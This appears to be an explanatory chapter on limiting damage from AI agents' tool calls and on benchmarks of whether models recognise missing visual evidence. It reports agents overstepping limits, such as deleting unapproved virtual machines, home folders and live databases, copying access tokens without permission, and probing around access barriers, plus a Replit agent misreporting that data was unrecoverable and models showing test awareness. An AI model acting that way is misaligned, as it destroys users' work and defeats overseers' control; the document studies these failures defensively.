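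Either way, the agent should have confirmed that the new folder existed before moving anything into it. It may have been unable to, because the folder was meant to be outside the project directory, and the agent said in its last message that its security settings prevented a search there. If so, it was moving files into a place it couldn't read. The agent lost track of its own action, which is a different failure from deleting things it never inspected. It could have copied one file, checked that the copy had arrived, and deleted originals only after confirming every copy. Without access to the destination, it should have left the files where they were and asked Gupta to move them.

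### What to do for each type of action

A developer can prepare for unclear results when drawing up the tool inventory. Besides the delay before a result appears, the inventory should record whether each service accepts keys and the longest time a request can take. The right response to a timeout then depends on the action:

| Type of action | Before sending | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can repeat it safely, such as a charge with a key or setting a ticket to "closed" | Create a key if the action needs one, and save it | Resend the identical request with the same key until the service answers, but stop before the key expires |
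| The agent can read it back, and the service guarantees a maximum delay | Include a unique reference, such as an invoice number | Wait for the maximum delay plus the time results take to appear, then check, and resend only if the action is missing |
| The agent can read it back, but nobody knows the maximum delay | Include a unique reference | Check, and stop if the action is there. If it isn't, ask someone who can see the service's queue |
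| The agent can neither repeat it safely nor read it back | Look for another route, or agree with the user what to do if the result is unclear | Don't resend, and report the outcome as unknown |

The agent should save the key before it sends the first request. Otherwise, if it crashes and restarts, it may create a new key and charge the customer again. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and details, and a time period. Their software reuses that key for retries, but an agent that recalculated it in the next time period would get a different one. Two separate $40 purchases in the same period would get the same key, and the customer would pay for only one. A key based on the order number avoids both problems.

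A unique reference matters for a similar reason. If a customer has bought the same item twice, a $40 charge in the list may belong to the other order. The agent would then conclude that the new charge had worked when it hadn't.

For actions without a known maximum delay, the developer can still decide that some duplicates are acceptable. In the card example, an empty list left a 9% chance that the charge was in a queue. If a double charge costs $30 to fix and a missing one costs $2 to follow up, resending has an expected cost of about $2.73 and not resending costs about $1.82, so the agent should not resend. For a duplicate line in an internal log, which harms nobody, it could resend. The query is still worth making before either choice, because finding the charge would show that no resend is needed.

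The agent's final report needs a third status, "unknown", besides "done" and "failed". For the card charge, it should state the amount, the time of each attempt, the key or reference, and what the last check found. A person can then look up the $80 charge with the provider before the customer notices it.

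## Damage outside what a software agent has inspected

A tool call can do exactly what the agent intended and still cause damage elsewhere. Suppose a coding agent wants to undo its own changes to a file called `app.py`, the only file it has read. It runs this command:

`git restore .`

Git is a program that records versions of code. The dot stands for the whole folder, so Git discards every edit to the folder's tracked files that nobody has staged or committed. If a colleague has spent the morning editing `billing.py` in the same folder, that work is gone and Git has no copy of it. If the agent then reads `app.py` again, it would see the result it wanted.

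Let $W(a)$ be everything that action $a$ could change, and $I$ everything the agent has inspected recently enough to rely on. The part at risk is

$$U(a) = W(a) \setminus I$$

that is, whatever the action could change and the agent hasn't inspected. Here $I$ contains one file and $W(a)$ contains every tracked file in the folder. This is a known blind spot, because the agent can tell from the command alone that it reaches files it never opened.

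The agent can shrink $U(a)$ by naming only `app.py` in the command, or by first listing which files have changed and reading the differences. Naming the file isn't always enough, because the colleague may have edited `app.py` too. The list of changes goes out of date if somebody edits a file after the agent has looked.

### The virtual machines in the GPT-5.6 system card

OpenAI recorded a clear case of this during its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. It first published a system card, its safety report on a model, with a limited preview in June 2026, and released the updated version, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July.

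A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which the card labels 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names in one namespace (a group of named resources), so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes on them and forcibly removed worktrees (working copies of a code repository). It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

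The failed search showed only that the names weren't in the namespace Sol had searched, which was no evidence that the user meant other machines. Even if Sol had guessed the right machines, it would have needed to check for unsaved work before removing anything. The card describes destructive cleanup on the wrong machines but doesn't establish that the machines themselves disappeared, although some later accounts describe Sol as deleting them.

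OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that actions are allowed unless "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". It gives deleting cloud data without approval as an example of severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the level for behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

To estimate how often this happens, OpenAI took past coding conversations from inside the company, had each model produce the next turn, and used a monitor to classify the result. Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan's blog post on the deletions, gives the rate of destructive actions as 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5.

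Vaughan concludes that a heavy user would almost certainly experience a destructive action within a working week. Vaughan treats the 0.019% figure as a rate per action, but OpenAI classified whole turns, which can each contain many commands. At that rate per turn, if turns were independent, the chance of at least one destructive action would be 17% in 1,000 turns and 61% in 5,000. OpenAI also warns that its internal work differs from outside use. Its staff often run the model at the highest reasoning effort, which OpenAI suspects makes the model more persistent.

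The monitor can also miss damage, because it judges what happened largely from the model's reasoning, and in the simulation another model supplied most of the tool replies. If neither the reasoning nor the replies mention a colleague's unsaved file, the monitor may have nothing to flag. The measured rates are therefore better evidence about reckless decisions than about accidental damage that nobody noticed.

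### The Codex deletions of July 2026

Within days of the July card, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began reporting lost files. According to it-daily, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos then reported that the model had deleted the entire live database that his software ran on. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) lists the reports as an AI incident.

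Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, answered on 16 July in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened under these conditions:

- The user had turned on full access and was running Codex without a sandbox, which would have limited the files it could change, and without automatic review of its commands.
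- The model tried to change `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, so that it pointed to a temporary folder.
- The model then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

Pointing `$HOME` at a temporary folder is a common way to stop a test from touching a user's real settings. Sottiaux didn't explain exactly how the mix-up happens, but the change may have applied in one command session while the deletion ran in another. The command would then delete the user's real home folder instead of the temporary one. The agent could have checked by printing the folder's full path in the same session, immediately before deleting it.

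This explanation fits the loss of files on a Mac, but it doesn't obviously explain a deleted production database, which would normally be outside anyone's home folder. Vaughan reports that in Lemos's case Sol had decided, unprompted, to run "destructive integration tests". Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says the cause applies "almost always", which is stronger than Sottiaux's "most commonly".

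OpenAI released a new version of the Codex command-line program on the same day. According to Vaughan, it recognised more forms of forced deletion and gave clearer reasons when it rejected a command. That helps with familiar commands, but a list of dangerous patterns can't cover every way to delete data, such as running a test script with an innocent name that empties a database.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service, had deleted his project's live database even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it. The agent later attributed the deletion to database queries that had returned no results. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its own behaviour without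 access to the actual cause. Replit apologised and began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent's experiments would no longer affect customers' data.

### Training an agent to leave other people's edits alone

Developers can also train models to expect other people's work in the same folder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits partway through a task. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's work, and the model earned a reward for not reverting them. OpenAI also instructed the model, through the Codex program, to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

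GPT-5.2-Codex had already received this training by December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). To measure the effect, OpenAI tests whether the model avoids destroying a user's changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the model has to undo its own work after a long task while leaving the user's work in place.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Harder test: user's work preserved | Harder test: perfect reversion |
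|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Training with a simulated user can't easily explain the whole jump to 0.88, because GPT-5.2-Codex had the same kind of training and scored only 0.01 above its predecessor. OpenAI later disclosed that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautionary prompts, so the scores reflect prompting as well as training. The gain was also narrow, since GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work less often than the model before it on the harder test. Scores on that test rose only with later models, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 specifically to revert its own changes while protecting simulated user work.

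Later models kept part of the gain. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to train the models to be cautious without the extra prompting. Sol scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same tests, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. An agent that did nothing would score perfectly on avoidance, so it is more useful to measure how often a model both completed the task and left the user's data alone. Sol and GPT-5.5 each did this in 44% of cases.

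These tests place the conflicting edits in the workspace, where an agent can find them by looking. They don't show what a model will do about a machine it has never connected to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer with simulated office tasks that include ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI added a written policy on when to ask for approval, the rate was 0.0% for both.

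OpenAI also repeated its simulation of internal coding work on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Those flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour besides deletion. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this awareness could have made Astra look more careful than it would be in real use. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol.

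### Penalties for side effects

A *side effect* is a change an agent causes that is not part of its task. Before language-model agents became common, researchers had proposed subtracting a penalty for side effects from an agent's reward, so that nobody would have to list every possible kind of damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states harder to reach:

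$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after the agent's action and $s'_t$ is the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing. $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent could get from $x$ to $s$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. The sum includes only losses, so opening up new possibilities adds no penalty.

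*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could expect for an auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random, because destroying something tends to affect many goals at once. The absolute value also penalizes the agent for gaining abilities, which discourages it from accumulating power.

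The Git example shows where both methods fail. Suppose the state records whether the agent's changes to `app.py` are in place and whether the colleague's edit to `billing.py` exists, giving four possible states. The agent can always redo or undo its own changes. It can destroy the colleague's edit but can't recreate it. For simplicity, let $R$ be 1 for any state the agent can reach and 0 otherwise.

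| Command restores | States still reachable | Penalty using the full state | Penalty using only what the agent has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| `app.py` alone | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole folder | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last column, the agent's model of the world contains only `app.py`. Both of that file's possible states remain reachable after either command, so the penalty is zero. Attainable utility preservation has the same problem. If one auxiliary goal is to keep the colleague's edit to `billing.py`, restoring the whole folder reduces $Q_i$ from 1 to 0, but an agent can't detect this drop if it calculates $Q_i$ from a state that omits the file.

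A belief state can partly repair this by averaging the penalty over everything that might be there. If the agent gives a 2% chance to unsaved work by somebody else, restoring the whole folder has an expected reachability penalty of 0.01 instead of zero. For the second method, the order of the calculation matters:

$$\sum_s b(s) \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big| \;\ge\; \sum_i \Big|\sum_s b(s)\big(Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\Big|$$

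Suppose a command is equally likely to lower or raise an auxiliary value by 1, depending on what is in an unread file. If the agent calculates the penalty in each possible state and then averages, the penalty is 1. If it averages the changes first, the loss and the gain cancel and the penalty is 0. A developer should therefore use the first method. Neither method helps if the agent gives the colleague's edit a probability of zero.

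In a simulator, the developer can calculate the penalty from the full state even though the agent sees only part of it. OpenAI's training with conflicting edits is similar for one kind of damage, because the training system made the edits and could check whether they survived. After deployment, nobody has the full state, so a penalty can shape how the agent behaves but can't be used to check for damage while it works.

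### Limiting damage that the agent can't see

**Narrow permissions.** The most direct remedy is to make $W(a)$ smaller. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default without network access and in a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that is typically limited to the current project folder. An approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Under these defaults, an attempt to delete the home folder would fail even if the model had confused the two folders. Vaughan found no report of a July deletion that happened while the sandbox or an approval step was active, though public reports are an incomplete sample.

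The sandbox doesn't protect the colleague's edits to `billing.py`, because they are inside the folder where the agent is allowed to write. Giving each agent a separate copy of the repository would protect them. Broader credentials also have to be out of the agent's reach. In another incident in the OpenAI card, a job on a remote machine couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol found access tokens in hidden caches on the local machine and copied them to the remote one without permission. In OpenAI's tests where the environment refused access, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in 19%. The tests mostly involved low-stakes situations without the usual external safeguards, but they show why permissions should be enforced by technical limits instead of instructions.

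A second model can review commands before they run, as automatic review does in Codex, but it can share the agent's mistake. Vaughan describes a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent was rewriting a project in another programming language, judged the rewrite complete enough and set out to delete the old project. The reviewer approved the deletion. To catch the error, it would have needed to check whether the rewrite was finished, which is a much larger job than judging one command.

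**Dry runs.** A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. The agent, or ordinary code around it, can then compare the list with what the agent has read and stop if the list includes anything else. In the Git example, `billing.py` would appear on the list. The real command should then act on the exact items listed rather than search again for everything that matches a pattern, because a new file could match in the meantime. A dry run tends to cover only direct effects. Deleting a customer's record may trigger another program to cancel their orders, and the dry run may not list that.

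**Snapshots.** A snapshot is a saved copy of the system that people can restore. It needs to be somewhere the agent can't delete, since a backup inside the home folder would be lost if the agent deleted that folder. Restoring a snapshot can also erase other people's work. Suppose an agent deletes a database table at 10:20 and somebody restores the whole database at 10:50 from a snapshot taken at 10:00. Everything other people wrote to the database during those 50 minutes is lost. It is safer to restore the snapshot to a separate place and copy back only the missing table, although changes made to that table between 10:00 and 10:20 would still be missing.

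An agent can also delay a deletion by marking the item as deleted or moving it to a holding area, so that the service erases it only after a set period. For a virtual machine, this could mean shutting it down without erasing its disk. The period should be longer than the longest normal gap between uses. A week may be enough for a machine used every day, but the owner of a table that feeds a quarterly report may not notice it is missing for three months. Shutting down a machine still interrupts any work in progress, so the agent should check for active processes first. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no holding area unless the developer builds one.

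### Labels that identify destructive tools

A tool's description can include a label that tells the agent what kind of change to expect. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets the maker of a tool mark it as read-only, destructive or idempotent (safe to repeat), but treats these labels as advice. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether small models learn to act on such information. They built a simulated office with 18 tools, each with one of four labels:

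| Label | Meaning | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer without touching stored data | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that somebody can correct later | Read the data first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Propose the action and wait for confirmation |

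Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't take it back once the recipients have read it. Each tool also declares which records it reads and writes. Software can therefore check from a log whether the agent read each declared record before changing it, and so whether $U(a)$ was empty for those records.

Before fine-tuning, the model Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks and changed unrelated records in 10% of them. After fine-tuning on correct examples, it completed over 99% of these tasks, and the version that Kovalenko and Redchych report in most detail broke none of the safety rules. They then tested it on 547 online shop tasks with 17 tools it had never used. The original model paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 7 times in these tasks, and the main fine-tuned version did so 24 times. Fine-tuning had taught the model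 to confirm familiar office actions but had made it less careful with unfamiliar ones.

The training examples hadn't shown the model the labels. When Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the examples, unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19. The drop in violations per task was not statistically significant. The share of purchase tasks that the model completed correctly, with confirmation, rose from 32% to 50%. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment can't separate the effects. It also used one model with four billion parameters, so a frontier model might make better use of the same labels.

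Another training method cut the number of destructive calls to 5, but success on the shop tasks was 16.6 percentage points lower than for a control given the same amount of extra training. An agent can therefore make fewer destructive calls while becoming less useful.

A developer can make a label more useful by having ordinary code enforce it. The program that connects the model to its tools can hold every call labelled "destructive" until a person confirms it, whichever model made the call. This relies on someone having labelled the tool correctly. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools that found such labels common but too coarse to describe what a call does. A general tool for running commands has the same label whether it deletes one temporary file or a whole home folder, so the code has to examine the command as well.

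A user can also approve an action on the wrong target. In 12 of 29 cases in a harder set of office tasks, one fine-tuned version deleted the wrong one of two events with the same title, although the user had given the date. The simulated user in these tests agreed to every proposal, so the agent could follow the confirmation rule and still delete the wrong event. A useful approval request would show an event's date and attendees, or a virtual machine's full name, owner and any unsaved work.

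## Testing whether models know what they cannot see

Labels, dry runs and approval requests are checks that developers build around a model. Developers could rely on them less if the model could detect when it lacked evidence. A test of this ability can measure three things. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a shelf, and a cereal box hides the back. The robot runs on a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text.

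- The model *registers* the gap if its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the image) differ according to whether it has the evidence it needs.
- The model *says* so if it answers that it can't tell whether a cup is behind the box.
- The robot *acts* accordingly if it moves the box or looks from another angle before reaching.

A model can register that something is hidden, say so, and act accordingly, but none of these guarantees the others. It could register the gap and still answer "yes" to a question about what it can't see. It could also say that it can't see behind the box and then reach there anyway. Some agents report success after charging a customer twice, which shows how much a model's statements can differ from its actions. A robot whose controller always slows it down near hidden areas could act well without saying anything. Most published tests measure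 only what models say.

### Why a fair test needs matched pairs

A test of whether models know what they cannot see needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. If no question could be answered from the video, a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100%, even though it would be useless when the answer was in plain view. The answerable questions should also closely resemble the unanswerable ones. If all the unanswerable videos were dark and all the answerable ones bright, a model could score perfectly by abstaining whenever the video was dark.

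A matched pair of videos that differ in only one thing can test whether a model knows what it cannot see. In the first video, a ball rolls into the left bin. In the second, a wall hides the bins. If the model is asked which bin the ball entered and abstains only on the second video, it has responded to the change, but it may have responded to the wall itself rather than to the missing evidence. A stricter test would add a video in which the wall hides nothing relevant.

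### TRAPSBench

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, used a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs at Meta. The pairs are of four kinds:

| Why nobody can answer | Pairs | What changes within the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A wall hides the outcome | 202 | The video |
| The video stops before an outcome that is too sensitive to predict | 500 | The video |
| The question asks for a detail that the video doesn't show | 202 | The question |
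| The question has a false premise, such as "What is the weight of the red color?" | 500 | The question |

Three language models judge each reply by majority vote, reading only the text. A reply that expresses doubt but still commits to an answer counts as an answer. The score is

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\; \text{correct abstention} - \text{false abstention})$$

Accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains, and false abstention is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. GPT-5 Pro had 72% accuracy, 18% correct abstention and 0.7% false abstention, which gives a score of 0.72 × (0.18 − 0.007), or about 0.125. The published figure is 0.126 because the benchmark calculates a separate score for each of the four kinds of pair and averages them. A model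 that always abstains scores zero because its accuracy is zero, as does a model that never abstains, because both its abstention rates are zero.

The sixteen models were six versions of Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, five of GPT-5, three of Qwen3-VL, and the small open models Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. The standard prompt told each model that it was part of a robot and should give a final answer. It didn't mention abstaining. A "guided" version added an instruction not to guess if the evidence was insufficient, but to reply "I don't know".

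| Model | Accuracy | Correct abstention | False abstention | Score | Guided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 70% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 72% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% | 43% | 2.8% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% | 18% | 0.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.018 | 0.224 |

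The best score without guidance was 0.292, and the best with it was 0.568. A model's score can't exceed its accuracy on the answerable questions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 71% accuracy under the guided prompt, could have scored at most 0.71. It lost more by getting the physics wrong than by abstaining badly. Gemma gained little from the guidance because its false abstention rate rose to 25.6%.

When models failed to abstain, they usually made up observations. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 such failures from each of six models and found this in 87% to 99% of them. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an object entering from the right, hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and rebounding, although the video hid all of the object's motion.

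The study also reports that models caught impossible questions about four times as often as gaps in the video. For GPT-5 with medium reasoning, the ratio on the cut-off videos was 197. These ratios come from an earlier version of the benchmark, which the team later corrected. On the corrected videos, the same model abstained 6.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, which would lower the ratio to about 2.4. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two runs, so the new ratio isn't exact either, but the most extreme ratios are clearly unreliable.

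### Longer reasoning

More reasoning before the answer helped some models and hurt others:

| Model | Reasoning | Score | Guided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 0.199 | 0.376 |
| | On | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| | Default | 0.199 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-VL | Off (Instruct) | 0.246 | 0.441 |
| | On (Think) | 0.180 | 0.446 |
| GPT-5 | Off | 0.071 | 0.402 |
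| | High | 0.064 | 0.400 |

In 24% of the failures sampled from Qwen3-VL Think, the reasoning included doubt that the final answer left out. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 20%, so more doubt in the reasoning doesn't by itself lead a model to abstain more. Pramono and colleagues suggest that some training may reward reasoning that commits to an answer without penalising speculation. But the two Qwen models were trained separately, so they may differ in more than reasoning, and Think's disadvantage disappeared under the guided prompt.

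### Reading and changing the internal signal

To test whether a model registers missing evidence, the Meta team trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Each probe scores how likely an example is to be unanswerable.

The team measured the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable example scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two unanswerable examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The unanswerable example scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

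Probes trained and tested on the same kind of pair reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer. That proves little, because a video with a wall in it looks different from one without. The team therefore trained each probe on one kind of pair and tested it on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on hidden outcomes picked out false-premise questions about complete videos with an AUROC of 0.91, but the weakest transfer between kinds reached only 0.57. Each figure comes from the layer, out of 37, that did best on the test data, which inflates the results.

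The signal was present even when the model answered anyway. When the team kept only the unanswerable examples that Qwen had answered, the probe's score fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. Probes also transferred in Gemma and LLaVA, although Gemma's results dropped more under this restriction.

A probe only reads activations, so the team also changed them, a technique called *steering*. They averaged the activations $h$ at one layer over unanswerable examples and over answerable ones, and took the difference as a direction:

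$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar h_{\text{answerable}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar h_{\text{answerable}} \rVert}, \qquad h \leftarrow h \pm \alpha v$$

While the model wrote its reply, they added $\alpha v$ on answerable examples to make it abstain and subtracted it on unanswerable ones to make it answer. With $\alpha = 10$, and directions taken from a different kind of pair or from the same physical scenes, abstention changed as follows:

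| Model | Prompt | Answerable, after adding | Unanswerable, after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| | Guided | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Standard | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| | Guided | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Standard | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| | Guided | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

Steering hardly made Qwen abstain under the standard prompt, but it worked well once the prompt allowed "I don't know". Pramono and colleagues conclude that the standard prompt blocks Qwen from expressing a signal it has. LLaVA had no such block, so the block isn't a general property of vision-language models.

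Steering doesn't fix the problem. The steering direction from hidden outcomes made Qwen abstain on 90% of *answerable* videos in the cut-off set. The direction from cut-off videos had almost no effect on the hidden-outcome set, where abstention on answerable videos reached only 2%. Qwen therefore doesn't seem to have one general missing-evidence signal that a developer could amplify.

### What a probe shows about self-knowledge

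A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can extract the information from the model's activations. This is weak evidence that the model knows what it cannot see. A classifier could also tell from a photograph's pixels whether a wall blocks the view, but that wouldn't mean the camera knew the view was blocked.

The signal would count as self-knowledge only if it tracked the model's own lack of evidence and the model used it. The transfer from hidden outcomes to false-premise questions is some evidence for the first condition, because those questions come with complete videos and no wall. But the probe could have found something broader, such as a tendency to hedge, and the Meta team acknowledges that its steering direction might capture a hedging style. Researchers could also test whether the probe detects missing evidence or only walls by showing the model a video with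 a wall, then asking about the wall's colour and about the ball behind it. A probe that detects only walls would give both questions the same score.

Steering shows that changing the activations can change whether the model abstains, but not that the same activations cause it to abstain without steering. The team leaves that question to future work.

A probe's labels also limit what it can reveal. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model's answer to an image question depends on the image. Nobody can observe this directly, so the study infers the label by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. A probe that predicts this label well is predicting a pattern of behaviour, which the model may show without recognising that evidence is missing.

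Probing also requires access to a model's internals. The evidence that models register gaps on TRAPSBench comes from three small open models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 or Gemini has the same signal.

### Images that never arrived

A completely missing image should be the easiest gap to notice. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026), a Stanford study, sent models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to licence plates. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

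On average, models answered more than 60% of the time as if they could see the image. Gemini 3 Pro supplied a Texas licence plate number, and GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray. A common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

Models noticed the missing image more often in chat apps than through programming interfaces. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message largely removed that advantage. The line gives the model false evidence that an image exists, so some of the resulting errors are more understandable. But the same false evidence could appear in ordinary use if software records an attachment and the upload then fails.

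None of the 200 questions has a matching version with the image attached, so a program that always replied "no image attached" would get a perfect score. The study therefore shows how often models fail to notice that an image is missing, but not how well they can tell whether an image is attached.

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on benchmark questions without their images, using either the usual prompt or one that also said the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. Accuracy was lower when the model was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy fell in 23 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

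The study suggests that a model behaving as if it has an image exploits hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. But the added instruction also asked for a written reason, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on six benchmarks with the images removed, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model has looked at the image. An evaluator who uses answerable questions as a control should run them once without the images and discard those that models still get right.

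### Hidden objects and misleading views

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested models on spatial questions about simulated rooms. In some scenes they placed furniture in front of an object. If less than 5% of the object remained visible, "cannot determine" was the right answer to questions about its size, depth or position. Models could still answer whether the object was visible, so they couldn't succeed by abstaining whenever something blocked the view. In other scenes they moved the camera towards one of two objects, so that the smaller one could look larger.

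They measured abstention by precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on cases with missing or misleading evidence, and recall, the share of those cases on which the model abstains. The last row gives the precision a model would get by abstaining at random.

| Model | Hidden: precision | Hidden: recall | Misleading: precision | Misleading: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% | 73.6% | 6.2% |
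| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% | 46.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% | 48.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.9% | 8.4% | 61.5% | 8.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.0% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.8% |
| Random abstention | 22.0% | | 46.6% | |

None of the eight models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, exceeded 55% on both precision and recall in either setting. With hidden objects, every model's precision was well above chance, so the abstentions were informative. With misleading views, precision was barely better than chance for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Low recall is weaker evidence of failure in that setting, because a model might work out the true sizes from other cues and have no need to abstain.

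Models seem to fail in the two settings for different reasons. They generally did well when asked whether a hidden object was visible, but often still answered questions about its size or position. With misleading views, a probe of Qwen2.5-VL-7B could easily identify which object *looked* larger, but was close to chance at identifying which one *was* larger. The model can't report that appearance conflicts with reality if it has hardly any information about the actual sizes.

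The same error occurred with real photographs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues photographed 35 pairs of objects from two positions each and asked which object was larger. GPT-5 mini gave contradictory answers on 30 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23, each time choosing whichever object looked bigger in the photograph. Real objects don't change size when the camera moves, so at least one answer in each contradiction had to be wrong, and the researchers could tell this without measuring the objects.

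The study also comes closest to testing whether models *act* on missing evidence. When asked directly which of five views would best settle a question about size, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time. In a harder version, the model first got a misleading view and could either answer or abstain, and it chose another view only if it abstained. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 28.5% of these questions, answering 15.6% correctly straight away and abstaining and then choosing the right view on the other 12.9%. It abstained on 16.7% in total and chose the right view in roughly three-quarters of those cases, so its main difficulty was recognising that it needed another view.

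### Results on newer models

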